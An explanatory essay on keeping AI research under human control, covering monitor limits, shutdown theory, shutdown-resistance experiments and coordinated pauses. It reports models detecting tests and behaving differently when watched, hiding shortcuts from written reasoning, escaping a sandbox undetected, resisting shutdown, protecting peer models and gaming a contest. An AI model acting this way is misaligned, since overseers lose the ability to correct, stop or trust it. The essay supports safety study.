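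Risk tiers reduce delays by letting routine work continue without waiting for review. If they cut the review in the example from ten days to one, the project could run up to 100 times faster. But the review would then do less to slow the feedback loop. Who decides what is routine would also matter much more, since a dangerous change placed in the wrong tier would go ahead without waiting.

Like a waiting period, human sign-off between generations adds little delay when generations are long. A two-week review adds 8% to a generation that takes six months, but it doubles the length of one that takes two weeks. Companies would therefore have the strongest reasons to shorten the review during a rapid acceleration.

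### What monitors can see

People can review only a fraction of what automated researchers do, so they have to rely on tests and monitoring models for the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It also acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how people could lose the ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tested new models and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

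One of these problems is that models suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and a model that notices may give the answers its evaluators expect (summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

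A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could be approved even if it misbehaves at other times. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of cases where it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test in 96 of 100 test cases, only the other four can reveal how it normally behaves. There is a 66% chance that it behaves well in all four, in which case the person deciding whether to approve it would see no misbehavior in the whole test.

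Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this imaginary model. Considering that a situation might be a test is also different from recognising one. If the model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, it couldn't use that suspicion to behave well only during tests. The 96% becomes dangerous if the rate is much lower in ordinary use and the model acts on the difference. There is some evidence that models do act on such differences. AISI found that they sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

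Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. This works only if the model needs to write down the thinking that matters. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but they suggest that models can now do much more of their thinking where no monitor can read it.

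Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run only by the written reasoning would have thought the model had become much more honest. Google used the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

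This accident supports two parts of the proposals above. Ginns and colleagues would put changes to the training process in a tier that requires human approval, and a comprehension audit could check whether anyone on the team knew which text the penalty applied to. Neither measure would help if the people involved were confident but wrong.

Monitors that watch a model's actions instead of its reasoning also miss things. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions. AISI concluded that monitoring was still useful but saw no sign that the decline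 in detection would reverse by itself.

### How quickly people responded in 2026

AI agents reached real systems during several safety tests in the summer of 2026. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that developers responded quickly but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The public dates show how long some of the later stages took.

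| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | AISI discloses that agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, and pauses its riskiest cyber tests |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models |
| About 1 October | AISI resumes most of its testing |
| 6 October | OpenAI tells an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had delayed notifying affected parties |
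| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report on unintended actions by its models |

The interval that matters most for control is the time between an agent's first unauthorised action and the moment somebody noticed, which these dates don't show. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "sustained", so nobody stopped them at the first step. One change AISI made before it resumed testing was to monitor its tests in real time, which suggests that staff had previously learned much of what happened only afterwards.

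The delay at OpenAI came after people knew that something was wrong. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told the inquiry that the company had waited until it understood the facts before informing those affected. He said it had since learned that it was better to tell them even with partial information, according to Neely. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had shown that its monitoring worked, a precaution that didn't depend on fully understanding its models' behaviour.

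AISI's riskiest tests stayed paused for at least a month. A public institute can accept such a pause more easily than a company competing with other developers. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, as METR estimated, it would have lost about two months of progress at the old pace by freezing its research for one month.

Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation that shows how little time people might have to respond. Researchers put a hundred AI agents into a mock mathematics conference, and one of them discovered how to get credit for proofs that did not prove anything. Some agents copied it, while others reported the cheating, one of which sent the organisers a technical report with a proposed fix. The contest had collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and the organisers read the complaints only after it was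 over.

The warning in this case was early and correct, but the people it went to weren't reading it. An automatic freeze, like the one Ginns and colleagues propose, could have paused the contest at the first credible complaint. A false alarm would have wasted only the time someone needed to read the complaint.

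## What shutting down an AI system requires

An emergency freeze works only if the software stops when someone orders it to. Many people assume it will. President Trump, for example, said that we "always have something to stop them" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Lawmakers have called for AI kill switches, but Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

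### Four meanings of "switching it off"

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one process | Whoever operates that computer, or an automatic monitor | Seconds | The weights, from which the operator can restart the model |
| Withdrawing a service | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model | Minutes to hours | The developer's own use of the model |
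| Deleting or locking away the weights | Everyone who holds a copy, including backups | Hours to days | Successor models, code and data that the model helped to produce |
| Stopping every copy wherever it runs | Nobody alone | Unknown | Other models with similar abilities |

The times are rough estimates for a developer that still controls its own computers.

Ending one process interrupts only one experiment in the research loop. Withdrawing a model from customers leaves the loop running, because the developer can still use the model internally. Locking away the weights stops the model from contributing to further research, but its flaws may already have passed to a successor, which the developer would then have to retrain or lock away too.

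If the developer locks the weights away instead of deleting them, investigators can study what went wrong, and the developer can restore the service after a false alarm. However, someone could steal the weights. Deleting them prevents theft but also destroys evidence, so it makes most sense when the developer doubts that its storage is secure.

### Corrigibility

Today, a programmer who finds a bug can stop the program and change it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether programmers could still do this with systems as intelligent as people. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system lets people alter it or switch it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that any system it builds is corrigible too.

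The paper studies agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Under almost any such rule, an agent scores more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues set five conditions for the combined rule:

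1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents, including successors, only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its work if nobody presses the button, and c points for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 30%. By misleading its operators, the agent could lower that chance to 10%, at a cost of 1 point of work. Its expected scores are

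honest: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c

misleading: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c

The agent gains by misleading people if the reward c is below 5.5. If it could also give up 1 point to raise the chance of a button press to 50%, for example by doing something alarming, it would gain by doing so if c were above 12.5. A reward between 5.5 and 12.5 avoids both problems. But if the agent loses only 0.1 points by manipulating people, the safe range shrinks to between 9.55 and 10.25. A more capable agent would probably lose fewer points this way, so its programmers would have less room for error. The right reward also changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

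Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed a scheme called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The agent then has no reason to spend resources making a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues found two faults in the scheme.

One problem is that the agent may arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the score is 10. The correction then makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent expects more points if it builds the arm.

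The other fault matters more for the research loop. The agent will not give up anything, however small, to make the systems it builds obey shutdown commands, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose in a shutdown. It would leave out the stop mechanism to save a minute of work.

Shutting down is also hard to define. An agent managing a building site might endanger people by halting every machine at once, but if it first has to make the site safe, part of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

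Soares and colleagues treated the shutdown button as a toy model and concluded that nobody had a solution. Developers don't write a utility function into current language models, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. Even so, a developer that lets a model write its successor's code has to check separately that the successor will stop on command.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered an agent that tries to serve a person's interests but is unsure what they are. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. Switching off is worth 0, so

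incentive to wait = value of waiting − the larger of 0 and the value of acting at once

Suppose an AI agent is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the agent instead waits for a person who reliably tells good actions from bad ones, the person will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent gains by leaving its off switch alone because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out good or bad.

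Now let the person err 20% of the time, and let the agent be 95% sure that the action is good:

acting at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

waiting: 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4

The AI system no longer has an incentive to accept shutdown, because the person would block a good action 19% of the time and stop a bad one only 4% of the time. The table shows how reliable the person must be at different levels of confidence.

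| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

If the agent's confidence is justified, people may be better off when it doesn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent whose confidence is unjustified won't defer either. If it is 95% sure but the true probability is 60%, it acts at once and loses 2 points on average, while waiting for the same fallible person would have gained 3.2.

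Designers could make the agent less certain about the person's interests, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent more uncertain than the evidence supports becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the agent can learn about the person's interests only from the person's decision. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

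### Replies and later proposals

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any agent beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who cannot see everything. This extension matters for automated research, where a model may have far more information about an experiment than the person who approves it. Even a perfectly rational person would then veto some good actions for lack of information, and those vetoes would look like errors to the agent.

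Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. If programmers told an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and left it to find out what produces that, the agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty about how to reach a goal doesn't help if the agent is certain about the goal and the goal is wrong.

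Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a more radical idea in *Shutdown seeking AI*, which is to make shutdown the system's final goal. Such a system would have no reason to resist being shut down, and if it escaped control it would presumably shut itself down. But it might also do harm so that people would switch it off, a problem Goldstein and Robinson argue their proposal can overcome. A system that wanted to shut down could still leave other programs running.

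Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as this literature suggests. Thorstad examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what happens without a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad contrasts this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it but drops it when asked, because its preferences depend on whether someone has made a request.

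Thorstad also points out that most goals would suffer in a catastrophe that destroyed humanity, so a system that resists shutdown during an ordinary task won't necessarily resist when its actions would cause such a catastrophe. This holds only if the system can tell where its actions lead. It also applies only to the worst cases, and people could lose control through many smaller refusals. Thorstad's other criticism is that proposed technical solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. Competing developers would have a reason to avoid that tax, so it matters whether models really resist shutdown.

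### Experiments on current models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran the best-known experiments in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Palisade recorded resistance if a model still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad summarises the fullest version, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which covered thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

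Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The position of the instruction may explain the conflict, since Palisade put it in the user's message in some runs and in the system prompt in others.

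A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and read the model's reasoning to find out why it resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 1,000 runs in each condition:

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
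| Compliance matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted only immediate compliance as a success, so Gemini's 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. A run counted as a failure even if the model only looked around before complying. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied fully in all 500 of their runs each.

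Google DeepMind concluded that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and that the experiment is weak evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini also often raised the possibility of a trick. In 89% of the runs where it had an advance warning and did not comply, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

A reader replied below the post that the behaviour is worrying even without a survival drive. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, had summed up the reasoning years earlier as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On this view, the models avoided shutdown because it would have stopped them from finishing a task. Clear instructions outweighed that reason but didn't remove it, and developers can't write an instruction for every situation. The reader expected the tendency to grow as developers train models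 on longer tasks. The opposing reply was that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is no evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown.

To settle this, researchers would have to test whether models trained on longer tasks interfere more often in situations that their instructions don't mention. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, a company that ran a million agent sessions a day would see 3,000 failures daily. The tested models also date from 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

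Later work found models interfering on behalf of other models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* arranges the evidence in three stages: models that resist changes to their own preferences, models that act against people who plan to replace them, and models that protect others from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of the third behaviour, known as peer preservation. The researchers suggested that models might be imitating human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents. If monitoring models shared this tendency, a company couldn't rely on one AI system to switch off another. Ginns and colleagues propose a freeze carried out by ordinary software, which would avoid that weakness.

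### Whether copies stay where developers put them

Even a reliable off switch stops only the copies of an AI system it is connected to. Developers have usually been able to assume that a model's weights stay on the computers where they put them, but tests by the UK's AI Security Institute now make that assumption much less safe.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists reviewed its design, and nobody planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but if the true success rate were below 78%, the model would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)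 reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The model was also breaking into a network, not copying its own weights out of one. Weights are large files, and a copy is useless without powerful chips to run it. Hetzscholdt wrote in September, in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (2026), that no frontier model could yet complete the whole process of copying itself and staying in operation. He named identity checks and lasting access to computers as the main obstacles. That assessment predates the institute's results, and the dates in his title are one writer's forecast.

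The tests imply that a carefully designed network alone may not contain such a model. Someone also has to monitor the network and respond within hours, because the fastest run could be over before a team reads its alerts the next morning. A developer can add barriers, such as limits on how much data can leave the building, but it should no longer assume it knows where the model's copies are without checking.

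### Options after copies have spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme steps the United States could take at short notice if a hostile AI system had spread around the world. The study, from the research organisation RAND, leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, although Vermeer considers them likely to be a critical part of any response.

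| Option | What it would require | Expected collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | About 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the Earth's land | Failure of power, communications and computing, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the global internet | Control of network operators in many countries at almost the same time | Disruption of finance, public safety, traffic control and industry |
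| Releasing software that hunts the AI or uses up its computing power | Software able to compete with the AI but still under human control | Less physical damage, but possibly a second system out of control |

Vermeer found serious reasons to doubt that any of these would work. A building with metal walls can weaken an electromagnetic pulse tenfold, and data centres may be among the better protected buildings. If the AI survived in shielded machines or backups, people would have destroyed the equipment they needed to fight it. Other governments might also mistake the explosions used to create the pulse for the start of a nuclear war.

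The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, so Vermeer considers physically disconnecting all of it impossible in the time available. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses would be more practical, but a capable AI could use the addresses directly. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove its copies without the internet to coordinate.

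Vermeer considers hunting software somewhat more promising, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could. But restrictions that kept the hunting software under control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue system. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is essential.

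Partial success may not last, because the surviving copies can form a feedback loop of their own. If searchers have a 99% chance of finding each copy, and the chances are independent, they find all of 100 copies only 37% of the time. Suppose each search removes 90% of the copies, and each survivor becomes five before the next search. The gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the number of copies halves every round. If each survivor becomes 20, the gain is 2, and the number doubles despite the searches. Cutting off the money and computing power that copies need would lower the gain even if nobody could find the copies.

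### Released weights

Copies of an open-weight model spread because the developer chose to publish the weights. The developer can remove the files from its website, change the licence or release a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. People can also modify their copies and pass them on. Publishing the weights is therefore irreversible, even if the model never resists shutdown.

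That permanence also has benefits. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws its service. Outside researchers can study the model without asking permission. But nobody can have these benefits and also the power to stop every copy, so developers have to test for safety before release. If they later discover a dangerous ability, they can only warn people and strengthen defences against it.

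Withholding a model's weights doesn't keep its abilities scarce forever. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone has demonstrated it, as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then have a reason to acquire the capability, and enforcement may eventually become too burdensome. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, for instance, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later, even without cheaper chips. Withholding the weights still gives others time to prepare that they would not have if the developer published them.

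### Knowledge, authority, reach and cost

A successful shutdown must reach every copy of the system. It also requires someone who knows in time that it is necessary, has the authority to order it and can withstand the consequences of stopping.

To shut down an AI system in time, a government has to act on incomplete evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research settings. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 4, incidents are widespread, with measurable harm or evidence that a system is hiding what it does. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. If a government waited for certainty, the situation would reach level 5 before it ordered a shutdown, so it has to decide at level 4 or earlier, when some experts will still blame ordinary faults.

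Authority to stop an AI system is clearest when one company runs it, and much less clear when copies run elsewhere. In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed above all to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a national kill switch in September 2026. One objection was that stopping AI in Britain would not stop systems built in the United States. Hall reported the same month, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that experts were still considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it.

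The cost of stopping affects how much evidence people demand before shutting down an AI system. Suppose a shutdown costs a company $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if the danger is real. For society, the shutdown is worthwhile once the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, it has a financial reason to wait until the chance exceeds 10%. This is an argument for letting someone outside the company order a shutdown, although an outsider may know less about the system and learn of the problem later.

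A shutdown also harms customers. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that one could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for it. Some institutions may be unable to cope with a shutdown at all. A developer whose customers have practised working without its model can shut it down on weaker evidence, because a false alarm would disrupt them less.

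## Slowing or pausing several developers together

A company that stops its research alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals. So even a company that wants to slow down may keep going because it expects the others to.

### Why each developer's progress pushes the others

A better model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for computing power that helps train a still better model. Competition links each developer's loop to its rivals' loops. When one developer pulls ahead, customers and investors may leave the others, so each rival has a reason to spend more too.

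Suppose two companies each spend 80 cents more for every extra dollar the other spends. If the first spends an extra $1 billion, the second adds $0.8 billion, the first adds another $0.64 billion, and so on. The gain is 0.64, so the increases shrink and their combined extra spending levels off at $5 billion. If each spent $1.10 more for every extra dollar instead, the gain would be 1.21, and spending would rise until money or chips ran out.

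By the same arithmetic, one company's cuts could lead to cuts at the other. But that requires companies to respond to a rival's slowdown as strongly as to its progress, and a company that expects to gain its slower rival's customers has little reason to respond that strongly.

Debt makes a pause more expensive. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. At an interest rate of 5%, the companies would owe about $15 billion a year in interest on those bonds, whether or not the chips they bought with the money earn anything. During a pause in training, the companies could still earn some income by using the chips to serve customers, but investors put in their money expecting growth.

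The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the maker's chips. The Bank warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others, though it has seen only limited spillovers so far. A pause that lowered one company's expected earnings could therefore hurt its suppliers and lenders too, which gives governments a reason to hesitate.

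A loss of investor confidence could also slow the loop, but nobody could choose when that happened, and a company short of money might cut its safety research first.

### The pause game

Two developers can both want a pause and still race. Suppose each scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 7 | 4 |

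Each likes a joint pause best, even better than winning alone, because it fears losing control of its own models. The worst outcome is to pause while the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, the expected scores are

pausing: 10p

racing: 7p + 4(1 − p)

Pausing is better for a developer only if the probability p that its rival also pauses is above 4/7, or about 57%. A developer that puts this probability at 50% will race, although both would be better off if both paused. The rival does the same calculation, so each developer also has to guess how much the other trusts it, and a rumour that makes one trust less makes the other trust less too.

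Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a secret race early enough for the other developer to resume without falling behind, in which case both score 4. Verification makes pausing less risky and cheating less rewarding, so a developer needs less trust to pause. The last column below is for a more ambitious developer, which values winning alone at 13 instead of 7.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed if a joint pause is best | Trust needed if winning alone is best |
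|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | Never pauses |
| 50% | 31% | 57% |
| 80% | 13% | 16% |
| 90% | 7% | 7% |

Good verification can thus make even the ambitious developer pause, as long as the chance of catching a cheat is above one third.

A joint pause fails if inspectors catch a cheating developer too late, because that developer keeps its lead. It also fails if a developer doesn't want to pause. A company that thinks the danger is small might value a race at 11 and a joint pause at 10, and even perfect inspectors could only confirm that it was racing. A government could change that by, for example, cutting off the company's chips, which might reduce the value of racing to 8, below that of the pause. Each additional developer also adds another chance of failure. If six developers each have a 95% chance of keeping to a pause, and these chances are independent, all six will do so only 74% of the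 time.

### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Its research institute would help build the systems developers need to check whether others had really stopped. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if those systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic set out several conditions:

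- Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.
- The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic did not say what the trigger or end point should be. By November it had declared that its own threshold for accelerating research had been met, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. The companies would have to agree on a measurement before they could set a common trigger.

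Anthropic accepts that it could pause alone immediately, but argues that this would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe.

A reader commenting on Anthropic's essay explained when this reasoning favours racing. A company that thinks catastrophe is certain should stop. But if it thinks the chance is moderate and its own safety methods are better than its rivals', it may reduce the danger by staying ahead. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it leads and 20% if a rival leads. Stopping alone would then double the danger. However, several companies can each believe their own safety methods are the best, and at most one of them can be right. Their race might also raise both percentages by leaving everyone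 less time.

### The critics

Some critics think Anthropic doesn't mean its proposal for a joint pause and made it to impress investors before its share sale. The company was then valued at $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company doesn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted that the proposal came before the share sale. Suspicion in China matters because a joint pause would work only if Chinese developers believed the offer.

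Others suspect that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused it of a "regulatory capture agenda". Nolan notes that the company rejects this accusation. A pause would keep developers in their existing positions relative to one another, and Anthropic was near the top.

A third group rejects the premise. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), by internet policy researchers at IGP, disputes the claim that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that AI writing more code shows the technology is helpful but falls short of "a great leap". METR later found that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled, which makes this objection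 weaker than it was in June but doesn't show that the research loop sustains itself.

Giansiracusa also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and named Elon Musk as someone who would never agree. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. They gave up nothing by agreeing publicly, so this doesn't refute Giansiracusa, but a joint slowdown no longer looks as unlikely as he suggested.

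The company's interests are a reason to doubt its sincerity, but they have no bearing on whether a joint pause would make people safer. Anthropic could answer the charge that its position is only talk by accepting a disadvantage in advance. Another reader of Anthropic's essay suggested that it sell outsiders the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years. The 14-day wait it has since promised is a real disadvantage, though a small one.

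People at rival companies have also called for ways to pause or slow automated AI research if necessary, in a September white paper reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton are among the white paper's co-authors.

### How long a leader could pause

The best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated this from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

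If the leaders stopped, how long it would take others to draw level depends on both sides' speed:

time to draw level = gap / (rivals' pace − leader's pace)

Both paces are relative to the leader's old pace, so a rival that moves half as fast has a pace of 0.5.

| | Three-month gap | Gap of six and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops, rivals match its old pace | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Leader stops, rivals move half as fast | 6 months | 13 months |
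| Leader halves its pace, rivals match its old pace | 6 months | 13 months |
| Both move at half the leader's old pace | Never | Never |

The second row may be more realistic than the first, because followers learn from the leader's models and published methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up, which implies that Chinese developers would move at one third to two thirds of the leader's pace.

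Three months is very little time for the work a pause is meant to allow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a similar assessment during the pause would leave about two weeks to fix any problems it found.

But a company that paused alone could have much less time than these gaps. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, whose models are also closed. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index, so if Anthropic stopped alone, another American company could pass it within weeks. The three months are closer to the time all the leading closed developers would have if they stopped together and open-weight developers carried on.

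The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. American companies use models internally before release, which could make the true gap longer, but Chinese companies may hold models back too. Benchmark scores miss skills that nobody tests, and the gap varies by skill, as the larger one in cybersecurity shows. A rival that stole the weights of an unreleased model could also close the gap in a day.

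If progress accelerates, a gap in months is also a poor measure of how far apart two developers are. At the pace calculated earlier, a year of progress takes five weeks, so a three-month lead would amount to about 2.6 years of progress. The leader would then be much further ahead, and a rival would gain much more by cheating on a pause.

### Checking that others have stopped

Anthropic thinks even detecting a breach, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. It uses the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, but a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips that also have ordinary purposes.

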